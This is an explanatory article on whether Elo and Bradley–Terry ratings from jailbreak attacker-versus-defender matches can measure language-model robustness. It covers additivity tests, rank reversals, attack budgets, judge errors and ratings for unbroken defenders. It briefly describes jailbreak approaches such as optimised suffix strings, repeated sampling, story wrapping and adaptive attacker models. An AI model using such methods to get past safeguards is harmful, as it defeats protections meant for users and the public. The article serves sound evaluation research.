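# Can skill ratings from attacker-versus-defender matches measure how robust a model is?

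## What skill ratings and robustness scores measure

A skill rating is a number that summarises a player's results against other players. The best-known is the Elo rating in chess, which Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds for a game between them. For a language model, robustness means following its rules when someone tries to make it break them. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that draws out an answer the model's makers trained it to refuse.

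Some researchers and public websites now treat each attempt to break a model as a match between an attacker (a person, a program or another model) and a defender (the model under test, with any filters and instructions that protect it). They use the results to compute a rating for each attacker and defender. The question is whether the defender's rating measures its robustness, and if so, in which sense.

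People want a number for robustness because the common tests have known faults. Most safety tests are static benchmarks, which *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes as fixed collections of prompts that evaluators reuse across model generations. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, explains why these become outdated: developers patch models against prompts that used to work, test items leak into training data, and attackers invent methods that the benchmark lacks. A newer model can then look safe on the old prompts but still be easy to break with new ones.

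The other complaint is that an average doesn't reflect how strong the attackers were. A defender that stopped 95% of attacks may have faced experts or beginners. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the problem to how the field divides its work. Attack researchers tune their attacks against a fixed target, defence researchers score their defences against a fixed set of attacks, and one team's attacker never meets another team's defender. Ratings seem to fix both problems, because new attackers can join the contest as they appear and the calculation accounts for the opponent's strength.

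### The Elo formula, with one match worked through

Write $R_A$ for the attacker's rating and $R_D$ for the defender's. The predicted chance that the attacker wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_D - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. The 400 is a convention, and it makes a gap of 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a defender at 1500 meets an attacker at 1400. The gap is 100 points, $10^{100/400}$ is about 1.78, and the attacker's predicted chance is 1/2.78, or 36%. After the match both ratings move by an amount that depends on how far the result departed from the prediction:

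$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. With K = 32, a successful attack earns the attacker 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20 points, and costs the defender as many. They now stand at roughly 1420 and 1480, and the attacker's predicted chance in a rematch is 42%. Had the attack failed, the attacker would have lost about 12 points. An attacker who really does win 36% of the time gains 20 points in 36 matches out of 100 and loses 12 in the other 64, which comes to zero on average, so an accurate rating stays roughly where it is.

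K sets how fast ratings change. In chess, it is usually 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Elo update is a step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with K as the learning rate. Each update moves both ratings slightly towards values that would have made the result less surprising.

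### Fitting all the results at once

Updating ratings after every match suits chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count more. But it also makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the results into different orders. When the models were nearly equal, ratings from a single order were often unstable, and they became stable only when averaged over about 100 orders.

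The Bradley–Terry model removes the dependence on order. It gives each player *i* a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction as Elo in different notation. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Elo's 1978 book popularised the closely related chess system. Elo updates its ratings after each match, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that make the whole record of matches most probable, and has no step size K. *TILE* (2026) describes the result as the point that match-by-match Elo approaches as its steps shrink towards zero.

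Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a subtraction:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_i = \log \pi_i.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of a win, which is the natural unit of all these ratings. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has 1, and the 36% chance in the worked match has −0.58. One unit equals 400/ln 10 Elo points, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as about 173.7. Equal steps in log-odds can be very unequal steps in percentage points. An attacker who gains one unit goes from 50% to 73% against an evenly matched defender, but only from 1% to 2.7% against a very strong one. Ratings can therefore show differences between well-defended models that would be hard to see in a chart of percentages, where their attack success rates are all near zero.

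Balduzzi and colleagues show that once the ratings are fitted, every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if all players have the same schedule, those with the same number of wins receive the same rating, whichever opponents they beat. The strength of a player's opponents affects its rating only through the schedule.

The fit also fails to give a finite rating to a player who never loses. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite ratings: however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. A defender that no attacker has broken violates this condition, so its best-fitting rating is infinite. In practice, analysts add a mild prior assumption that pulls ratings towards the middle. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between objects that AI models design, uses a bell curve centred on 1000 with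 a standard deviation of 800. An unbroken defender's rating then depends partly on its record and partly on that assumption.

Both versions reached language models through a public website. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) had visitors put questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They ranked the chatbots by Elo, treating each vote as a match. Seven months later LMSYS, the research group behind the site, switched to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS's announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explained that the group had the complete history of votes, so it didn't need a method built for chess clubs updating their lists separately. It added that most language models do not change between matches, although companies can alter the models they host without notice. The scores still look like chess ratings, and people still call them Elo, but according to *Leaderboard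 Hacking* (2026) the site's current software computes Bradley–Terry strengths and rescales them to Elo's range. Much of what the AI literature calls an Elo score is also a rescaled Bradley–Terry strength.

### When the two sides have different jobs

In chess, anyone can play anyone, and each player takes both colours. Attack and defence have no such symmetry. Attackers meet only defenders. Two defenders never play each other, so every comparison between them runs through the attackers that both have faced. The formula becomes

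$$\log\frac{P(\text{attacker } i \text{ breaks defender } j)}{P(\text{defender } j \text{ holds})} = a_i - d_j,$$

with one list of attack ratings *a* and another of defence ratings *d*. LMSYS later applied a version of this to human players in its *RedTeam Arena*. Educational testing has used the same form for decades under the name of the Rasch model, in which a pupil's ability minus a question's difficulty gives the log-odds of a right answer. A defender, on this view, resembles an exam question more than it resembles a chess player, and its rating is a difficulty.

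Because two defenders never play each other, a rating gap between them predicts how much every attacker's odds differ from one to the other. If one defender is rated 100 points above another, each attacker's odds of breaking it are lower by a factor of 1.78. An attacker rated 1400 should break a 1500 defender 36% of the time and a 1600 defender 24% of the time. For an attacker rated 1800, the figures should be 85% and 76%. This is a strong claim, because it means the higher-rated defender is better against every attacker, and by the same factor. If it holds, there can be no intransitivity, meaning results that no single ordering can explain.

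A language model that attacks in some matches and defends in others needs two ratings, because a single rating would blur two separate skills. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play social games, including Resistance, in which a majority tries to keep secret saboteurs off its teams. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest majority-side rating of the ten, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a saboteur. The small model Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest majority-side rating, 603, but rated 1050 as a saboteur.

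It would also have reflected the rules of the game. Some roles win more often whoever plays them, and *Game Arena* (2026) warns that ordinary ratings tend to mix that built-in advantage with skill when players receive their roles at random. He et al. estimated the advantage by letting every player move at random and recording the gap between the sides. Attack and defence have a built-in advantage too, since the organiser decides how many tries an attacker gets and what counts as a break. The formula above does not separate that advantage from the ratings, so rules that are more generous to attackers raise every attacker's rating relative to every defender's.

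No rating on this scale means that a model is safe. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes nothing. Analysts set the zero point by convention, often by making the average 1000. A defender rated 1800 should stop an attacker rated 1000 about 99 times in 100, but lose half its matches to an attacker rated 1800. Estimating a defender's risk therefore requires knowing which attackers it will face, which its rating does not show. Rating drift, a change in what a given number means, also complicates comparisons between years.

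### Success rates and the terms of a match

Ratings would supplement or replace the attack success rate (ASR), which in its simplest form is the share of matches that the attacker wins. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name is misleading because published figures usually give the share of attack *goals* achieved. Each goal is one harmful request from a list, and the attacker may try it once or hundreds of times.

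Their main example compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The first optimised a string of characters to append to each request and took a single reply; its ASR was 31%. The second collected 392 replies to each request under varied settings, picked the most promising, and succeeded if that reply was harmful; its ASR was 89%. The original researchers concluded that the second attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two ASRs measure different things, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

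The attack budget is the number of tries, amount of time or computing power an attacker may use in one match. An ASR is usable only if its attack budget is stated. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives a typical specification: up to ten tries per goal, stopping at the first success, with ASR defined as the share of goals achieved within that limit. The budget matters just as much to a rating. If an attacker succeeds on 20% of single tries, and tries are independent, allowing ten tries per match raises its chance of winning to 89%. Its Elo rating would rise by about 600 points relative to the defender's, though neither of them has changed.

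The attacker in that experiment also adapted its method to the defender it faced. It was a language model that saw its last six attempts and the start of each reply before writing the next. *GuardVal* (2025) bases its evaluation on similar attackers, language models that refine their attempts to jailbreak other models, so the test changes with the defender's abilities. A static benchmark sends every model the same prompts.

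A second model usually judges who won each match, and its mistakes can favour one defender over another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Skill ratings computed from those verdicts would be skewed in the same way.

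Even when a match is judged correctly, the result can be attributed to the wrong part of the defender. Shen and colleagues ran thirty rounds with a deliberately minimal filter in front of a model, and every attack failed. The filter had blocked none of them, and the model had refused all thirty unaided. The perfect score was therefore due to the model, although the test was meant to evaluate the filter.

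### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" in at least three senses, and a defender can do well in one and badly in another.

One sense of robustness is **average resistance to a stated set of attackers**, which is the average share of matches the defender survives, with each attacker weighted by how often it turns up. Its value depends on which attackers are in the set. Most published attack success rates (ASRs) are based on this sense, and it suits anyone who expects ordinary misuse by a known mix of people.

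Robustness can also mean **resistance to the worst attacker**. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) take this standard from computer security and argue that a defence should be judged against the "strongest possible attacker", one who knows the design, adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. By this standard, the defender's average performance is irrelevant, because it is not robust if one method works reliably, however many others fail.

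The third is **the effort needed for a first break**. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow from classical security the idea of a work factor, which is the effort an adversary needs to get in. If one model complies with a harmful request at once and another complies only on the tenth try, both have an ASR of 100% after ten tries. To tell such models apart, the researchers counted the computing operations an attack needs to succeed on half its goals. They tested an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. After ten tries, its ASR was 99% against the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 97% against the largest. To succeed on half its goals, it needed about 16 trillion operations per prompt against the smallest model and 39 trillion against the largest.

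The second and third senses lead to a disagreement over what a defence is for. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a defence could protect a model by making attacks expensive, not only by making them fail, because real adversaries have budgets. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set cost aside, and say that a defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in a day should not be compared to the computational barriers that cryptography relies on. Who is right depends on the adversary, since a price of a few hundred dollars would stop a bored teenager but not a government.

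An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Two defenders, X and Y, face the same three attackers equally often, with one try per match. The attackers' costs per try differ, and tries are independent.

| | Defender X | Defender Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attacker 1 (cost 1 per try) | 20% | 0% |
| Success of attacker 2 (cost 10 per try) | 20% | 0% |
| Success of attacker 3 (cost 100 per try) | 20% | 60% |
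| Average success | 20% | 20% |
| Highest success | 20% | 60% |
| Expected cost of the cheapest first break | 5 | 167 |

On average resistance the two tie. X is better against the worst attacker, and Y costs over thirty times as much to break.

A rating has to pass a different test for each sense of robustness. To measure average resistance, it should correctly predict success rates, including for attackers and defenders that have not yet met. To measure worst-case resistance, it should rank defenders by how well each withstands the best attack on it, even if only one attacker in the pool, or none, has found that attack. The effort needed to break a defender is harder to measure because ratings are fitted only to wins and losses, so in a ten-try match a break on the first try counts the same as one on the tenth. A rating could still reflect effort if organisers repeated the matches with different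 limits on the number of tries, or if defenders that rarely lose also turned out to take more effort to break.

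## When one number per side can predict attack outcomes

The two-sided formula predicts every match, played or not, from a single number per player. With $L_{ij}$ for the log-odds that attacker *i* breaks defender *j*, it becomes

$$L_{ij} = a_i - d_j.$$

With 10 attackers and 20 defenders, 30 ratings replace 200 pairwise success rates. The ratings can predict those rates only if the rates follow a very regular pattern, which is easy to check.

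### A test with four pairings

Take two attackers and two defenders. Attacker 1's log-odds against defender 1, minus its log-odds against defender 2, come to $(a_1 - d_1) - (a_1 - d_2) = d_2 - d_1$. The attacker's own rating cancels out. The same subtraction for attacker 2 also gives $d_2 - d_1$, so the two differences must be equal:

$$L_{11} - L_{12} - L_{21} + L_{22} = 0.$$

This is the additivity test.

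A table that passes the test for every choice of two attackers and two defenders fits the model exactly. (With $a_i = L_{i1}$ and $d_j = L_{11} - L_{1j}$, passing the test implies $L_{ij} = a_i - d_j$ for every entry.) If a table fails once, no set of ratings reproduces it exactly, and an analyst can only look for the ratings with the smallest error.

Three invented tables, with attackers A and B and defenders P and Q, show what passing and failing look like:

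| | A breaks P | A breaks Q | B breaks P | B breaks Q | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Order holds, gaps do not | 50% | 20% | 80% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Rank reversal | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2.77 |

In the additive table, each attacker's odds of success against Q are a quarter of its odds against P, so you can calculate any one of the four success rates from the other three.

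In the middle table, Q is still safer against both attackers, but its advantage is 241 Elo points against A and only 50 against B. A fit to equal numbers of matches gives a single advantage of about 155 points and predicts success rates of roughly 45%, 25%, 85% and 70%. Each prediction is wrong by about five percentage points, which many users could accept.

The fit is worse for the rank reversal, where Q is safer against A and P is safer against B. It gives P and Q the same rating, gives A and B the same rating, and predicts 35% for every pairing, although none of the true rates is 35%.

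Measured success rates are noisy, so in practice the test value is never exactly zero. With 100 matches per pairing, the standard error in the middle table is about 0.47, so the value of 1.10 is a little over two standard errors from zero. The test gets much weaker when attacks rarely succeed. If all four rates were near 2%, the standard error would be about 1.4, and reducing it to 0.47 would take roughly 930 matches per pairing. A table of well-defended models can therefore pass the test just because the experiment had too few matches to detect a nonzero value.

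### Rank reversal takes the place of rock-paper-scissors

In an ordinary game, where everyone can play everyone, the corresponding test uses three players. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities only if, for any three players *i*, *j* and *k*, the log-odds of *i* beating *j*, *j* beating *k*, and *k* beating *i* sum to zero. Rock-paper-scissors fails this test because each player beats the next, so all three log-odds are positive.

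An attack contest contains no triangles, because attackers meet only defenders. The shortest closed loop runs from an attacker to a defender, to another attacker, to another defender, and back. The four-pairing test checks this loop, and a strong enough failure is a rank reversal. For example, a defender with a good filter for strings of nonsense characters might stop every attacker who relies on them but fall to attackers who wrap a request in a story, while another defender might have the opposite weakness.

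Elo can also rank players wrongly when they have a clear order from best to worst. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 usually beats both of the others and player 2 usually beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays the same number of games, player 1 wins 55% of its games overall and player 2 wins 70%, so Elo ranks player 2 first even though player 1 usually beats both of the others.

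That upset depends on head-to-head records, which defenders don't have. If defender P is safer than defender Q against every attacker, the average attack success rate against P is also lower, and a fit to a complete, balanced table will rank P higher. If P's advantage varies in size across attackers, the fit's predictions will be less accurate, but it will still rank P above Q. If P is safer against some attackers and Q is safer against others, no single ranking of the two holds for every attacker.

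### In a balanced table, ratings rank defenders by average success rate

Suppose every attacker meets every defender equally often. Because fitted ratings reproduce each player's total number of wins, defender *j*'s average ASR against *m* attackers satisfies

$$\text{ASR}_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the same function of $d_j$ for every defender, and it falls as $d_j$ rises, so a defender with a lower average ASR must have a higher rating. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the one-pool version of this result. The proof also covers unequal numbers of matches, provided that everyone draws opponents from the same mix.

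The argument holds whether or not the model is true, so it applies to tables full of reversals as well as additive ones. Defenders X and Y from the earlier example tied on average ASR, so they get identical ratings. The fit therefore predicts that attacker 3 will break each of them 40% of the time, although the true rates are 20% for X and 60% for Y.

So when the experiment is complete and balanced, switching from average ASR to Elo does not improve a leaderboard's ranking of defenders. Elo does add a scale on which gaps have a meaning, and predictions for individual pairings, but both are reliable only to the extent that the table is additive.

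Ratings start to earn their keep on rank when matches are missing or uneven. Consider another invented record:

| | Defender P | Defender Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker | 18 breaks in 90 matches (20%) | 1 break in 9 matches (11%) |
| Strong attacker | 8 breaks in 10 matches (80%) | 60 breaks in 90 matches (67%) |
| All matches | 26% | 62% |

Each attacker's odds of success against Q are half its odds against P. Q's overall rate looks bad because the strong attacker made most of its attempts against Q. The table is additive, so the fit recovers this ratio exactly and rates Q 120 Elo points above P.

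Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023) measured the benefit of this correction in exams, which have the same two-sided structure, in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*. They fitted the two-sided model to a real exam in which 35 students had all answered the same 22 questions, then simulated exams in which each student got a random 10 of the 22. Under simple averaging, the worst-affected student's expected grade was about 13 percentage points away from their grade on the full exam. Under a grading rule based on the fitted model, it was about 1.6 points away. The simulations assumed that the model was true, which favors the model-based rule, but on the real answers the model also predicted better than averaging when students answered at least seven questions.

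Chen and colleagues also describe two extremes where the correction makes no difference. It isn't needed when all students answer the same questions, and it can't be made when no two students share a question, because there is no overlap to base it on. Attack data can fall at either extreme. A standard automated benchmark sends the same attacks to every model, while a private red team (people hired to attack a model) may test only one company's model.

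Adjusting for opponents is safe only when the table is additive. Otherwise, the fitted ratings depend on who played whom even with unlimited data, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*.

### Disconnected players and unbroken defenders

Players' ratings are comparable only if a chain of matches links every player to every other. Suppose two companies each test only their own models with their own attackers. An analyst could add 1,000 points to every player in one company's table without changing the predicted outcome of any recorded match, so the data can't be used to rank one company's models against the other's.

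The chain doesn't require many pairings. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies the case where each possible pairing occurs at random with probability *p*. If the smaller side has *r* players, the network is probably disconnected when *p* is below about (log *r*)/*r*, and the fit works well once *p* exceeds a constant multiple of that. For 100 attackers and 100 defenders, (log *r*)/*r* is just under 5% of the pairings. Real testing isn't random, and companies that don't share their attackers can leave gaps in a network of any size.

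*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a linked network of matches is necessary but not sufficient for finite ratings. A defender that has never been broken still gets an infinite rating, however many attackers it has met, and an attacker that has never succeeded gets a rating of negative infinity.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, says an infinite rating gap is faithful to the mathematics but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since the loser might still win the next game. Adding a few imaginary results keeps the gap finite. One of Glickman's two methods gives both players in every pair the same small fraction of a win against each other. The other adds a "phantom player" of fixed strength and gives each real player one win and one loss against it, both multiplied by a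 weight the analyst chooses. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) similarly adds one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per player.

For an unbroken defender, the imaginary results matter a great deal. Suppose for simplicity that all its attackers are exactly as strong as the phantom. After *n* matches without a break, with weight *w*, its estimated odds of surviving the next match are (*n* + *w*)/*w*. In Elo points above the attackers, that gives:

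| Matches without a break | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 | 802 |
| 100 | 802 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the rating by about 400 points without any new evidence. Playing ten times as many matches has the same effect. A leaderboard could easily show one unbroken defender far above another only because more people had attacked it.

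Analysts can choose the weight by cross-validation, fitting the ratings to part of the data under different weights and picking the weight whose ratings best predict the rest. But Glickman warns that small or very one-sided datasets may not contain enough information for this. Records of unbroken defenders are completely one-sided, so the warning applies to them.

Sharing one phantom opponent between attackers and defenders creates another problem, because the imaginary results pull both sides towards the same strength, and hence towards a 50% success rate. That is a reasonable starting assumption for baseball teams, Glickman's main example, but not for attacks with a typical success rate of 2%. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the overall success rate separately and pulling each side towards its own average.

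### What the step size does to match-by-match Elo

Match-by-match Elo has the added problem of choosing a step size K. A larger K corrects rating errors faster but makes the ratings noisier. Under a standard approximation for small steps, chance alone makes the rating gap between two evenly matched players vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{173.7K}$ points. At K = 32, that is 75 points, enough to change a predicted win probability from 50% to 61%. At K = 1, it is only 13 points, but removing nearly two-thirds of an initial error takes about 350 matches, compared with about 11 at K = 32.

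Boubdir and colleagues found that ratings can adjust too slowly when K is small. They simulated three models in which A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never played C. With K = 1, C finished above B, at 1361 to 1343, even after averaging over 100 orderings of the matches. With K = 16, B finished correctly above C, at 1341 to 1333. B had lost many points to A, and at K = 1 the ratings had not moved far enough to bring C below B.

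For a defender that stays the same throughout the test, a single fit to all the results avoids the trade-off.

### Splitting results into an order and a cycle

When the additivity test fails, an analyst can measure how much of the table the ratings miss. For ordinary games with *n* players, Balduzzi and colleagues do this by splitting the log-odds in two. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone (counting zero against itself),

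$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L_{ij},$$

and the differences $r_i - r_j$ form the transitive part of the table. Whatever remains, $L_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)$, is the cyclic part. The split is unique, and the cyclic part vanishes exactly when Elo can reproduce the table.

In a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors where the favourite wins 90% of the time, the favourite's log-odds of winning are 2.20 in every match. Each player is the favourite against one opponent and the underdog against the other, so each player's log-odds average zero and all three ratings are equal. The transitive part is zero, and Elo predicts 50% for every match.

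Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps the rating and adds a few numbers per player to describe the cyclic part. In its simplest form each player gets a rating $r_i$ and a point $(x_i, y_i)$ on a plane, and the prediction is

$$L_{ij} = r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j).$$

The term in brackets is positive when *j*'s point lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from *i*'s, and it changes sign when the players swap places. Rock, scissors and paper can therefore sit a third of a turn apart on a circle, at (1.59, 0), (−0.80, 1.38) and (−0.80, −1.38). For rock against scissors, the term is 1.59 × 1.38 − 0, or about 2.20, which reproduces the 90%. The other two matches work the same way.

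Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on seven versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human professionals at Go, and on an older Go program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle. An AlphaGo version built around judging positions won 70% of its games against one built around choosing moves. The move-choosing version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version. Elo gave the wrong program the better odds in two of those three pairings. Multidimensional Elo favoured the right one in all three, with predicted win chances of 72%, 98% and 55%.

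The same idea carries over to attackers and defenders. Balduzzi and colleagues apply it to agents and tasks, where each score is the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty plus a remainder. They then break the remainder down into products of an ability that the agent has and a problem that the task poses. For attacks, the extended model would be

$$L_{ij} = a_i - d_j + u_i v_j.$$

Here $u_i$ might describe how far an attacker relies on one kind of attack, and $v_j$ how exposed a defender is to it. In the invented rank reversal, setting $u$ to 0.83 for A and −0.83 for B, and $v$ to 0.83 for P and −0.83 for Q, reproduces all four success rates, though four rates are easy to fit. If a single extra pair of columns, $u$ and $v$, explained most of the remainder in a large table, that would be real evidence of a shared weakness.

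### What the extra numbers cost

Adding $u$ and $v$ to the model improves its predictions, but it no longer gives a single ranking of defenders. Whether P is safer than Q now depends on the attacker. We can still sort the defenders by $d_j$, but that order describes performance against an average attacker, which may not match any real one.

Bertrand and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their disc rating also gives each player two numbers, and when the game has an order, one number is the player's strength and the other its consistency. The log-odds become

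$$L_{ij} = v_i v_j (s_i - s_j),$$

where *s* is strength and *v*, which is positive, is consistency. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. Whoever has the higher strength is the favourite, so the ranking survives. On an artificial game built to be a pure cycle, where *v* is no longer always positive, the disc rating cut the mean squared error on unseen pairings from 0.079 for Elo to almost nothing. The game had exactly the form that the disc rating assumes, so this mostly confirms that the method works. The more telling result is that, averaged over a collection of tables from other games, it predicted unseen pairings better than multidimensional Elo with fewer numbers per player. Bertrand and colleagues admit that the scores are harder to interpret when the game has no order.

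Two defenders can lack a single ranking if attacker strength affects one more than the other. Suppose P's log-odds of being broken equal the attacker's strength, while Q's equal half of it. An attacker of strength −2 breaks P 12% of the time and Q 27%. An attacker of strength +2 breaks P 88% of the time and Q 73%. P is better against weak attackers and Q against strong ones. A direct match could settle which of two chess players is stronger, but defenders never play each other.

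Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, also found that even when a game has a true order, the transitive part that multidimensional Elo or the disc method extracts can get that order wrong. They construct a game with a perfect order that the disc method breaks down into nothing but cycles. They fix this by squashing the margins of victory before computing Elo, so that a 55% record and a 95% record against an opponent count almost the same, and then reversing the squashing. Players then rank roughly by how many opponents they beat, which is right whenever an order exists. This fix relies on 50% being a meaningful line between winning and losing. In an attack contest, the organiser can change which side of that line a result falls on by changing the attack budget, so the fix can't simply carry over.

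### Where cycles are likely to appear

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy playing have few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many mediocre strategies that beat one another in cycles. If height is skill and width is the number of strategies in such cycles, these games are shaped like a spinning top. This suggests that a single number describes mediocre players badly.

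As part of their case, they prove that the cycles can be enormous. If both players can pass *n* bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of about $2^n$ strategies. Each strategy first signals its identity, then plays out the result prearranged for that opponent. In Go, players can exchange about 1,000 bits this way. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that ordinary players will meet them, since nobody trying to win would play like that.

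The experiments are closer to ordinary play. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. They put the players that an ideal strategy would mix between in the top layer, then repeated the process with the remaining players to form each lower layer. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, the layers were widest in the middle and narrow at the top and bottom.

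There are reasons to doubt that attack and defence have this spinning-top shape, which would make ratings most trustworthy among the strongest players, where the stakes are highest. The spinning-top claim is about symmetric games, in which both players have the same job. It also has exceptions, such as Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Blotto's layers kept getting wider as skill increased, because a better player needs more ways of dividing the troops. A defender who must spread limited training and filtering over many kinds of attack looks more like a Blotto commander than a Go player, but this is only an analogy, and measured tables of attackers against defenders are better evidence.

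### Elo can predict well when its model is wrong

Almost no real contest is exactly additive. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, and it failed on all of them: chess, Go, Scrabble, tennis, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For most of these, they split the matches at random, fitted ratings to each half separately, and checked whether the first half's ratings helped to explain the second half's results once the second half's own ratings were taken into account. If the model were true, the first half's ratings should add nothing.

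A failed test is weak evidence of a large error, because with a million matches even a very small error will cause a failure. So Tang and colleagues also compared how well the methods predicted the next match. They scored each one by its average log loss, a penalty that is 0.693 for always predicting 50% and lower for better forecasts.

| Dataset | Matches per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
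|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo predicted best in tennis and StarCraft, although its model was wrong. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a method's total error into the error that would remain even with the best possible settings and the error that comes from having to learn those settings from the matches. A richer model reduces the first and increases the second. With 50 matches per player, the second dominates. With thousands, it almost disappears, and richer models predict better if the results have a sizeable cyclic part. Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck that counter one another, has one. Chatbot Arena has plenty of data but so little cyclic structure that the extra numbers didn't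 improve predictions.

Votes for the better answer don't show whether jailbreaks are equally free of cycles, but the comparison suggests how many matches an attack experiment would need to find out. With 20 attackers, 20 defenders and 100 matches per pairing, each player has 2,000 matches, which is about where the richer models began to predict better than plain ratings in these datasets. A public contest in which each visitor makes a few attempts produces data more like the tennis records. Plain ratings may well predict best there, even if rank reversals are common, because each player has too few matches to reveal them.

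## How the choice of opponents changes a rating

A player's rating can depend on the match schedule, meaning how often each attacker meets each defender. Hamilton and colleagues prove that under Elo, any fixed schedule that links all the players has exactly one set of final ratings, at which every player's expected gain is zero. They also prove that if the log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules have different final ratings.

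For attackers and defenders, write $q_{ij}$ for the share of all matches that pit attacker *i* against defender *j*, $p_{ij}$ for the attacker's true success rate and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ for the rate that the ratings predict. The final ratings satisfy

$$\sum_i q_{ij}\,(p_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij}) = 0$$

for every defender *j*, and the matching sum over defenders is zero for every attacker. In an additive table, some set of ratings makes every bracket zero, so the shares $q_{ij}$ have no effect. In any other table, some predictions must be too high and others too low, and the schedule decides how much each error counts.

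### The proof, on a table of four success rates

Take two attackers and two defenders with opposite strengths:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 80% | 20% |
| Attacker B | 20% | 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues prove their theorem with spanning trees, schedules that link all the players without forming a closed loop. Here, a spanning tree uses three of the four pairings. Without a loop, the success rates of the scheduled pairings can't conflict, so the ratings reproduce them exactly. The rating gap between any two players is the sum of the log-odds gaps along the only route between them.

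Suppose A attacks both defenders and B attacks only defender 1. The defenders can then be compared only through A, whose log-odds of winning are 1.39 against defender 1 and −1.39 against defender 2. Defender 2 is therefore rated 2.77 units, or 482 Elo points, higher than defender 1. If instead B attacks both defenders and A attacks only defender 1, the defenders can be compared only through B, and defender 1 is rated 482 points higher.

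The general proof works the same way. If a table fails the additivity test, it contains a loop whose log-odds do not sum to zero, so two routes between the same pair of players have different total log-odds. The gap between the two players' ratings can therefore depend on which route the schedule includes.

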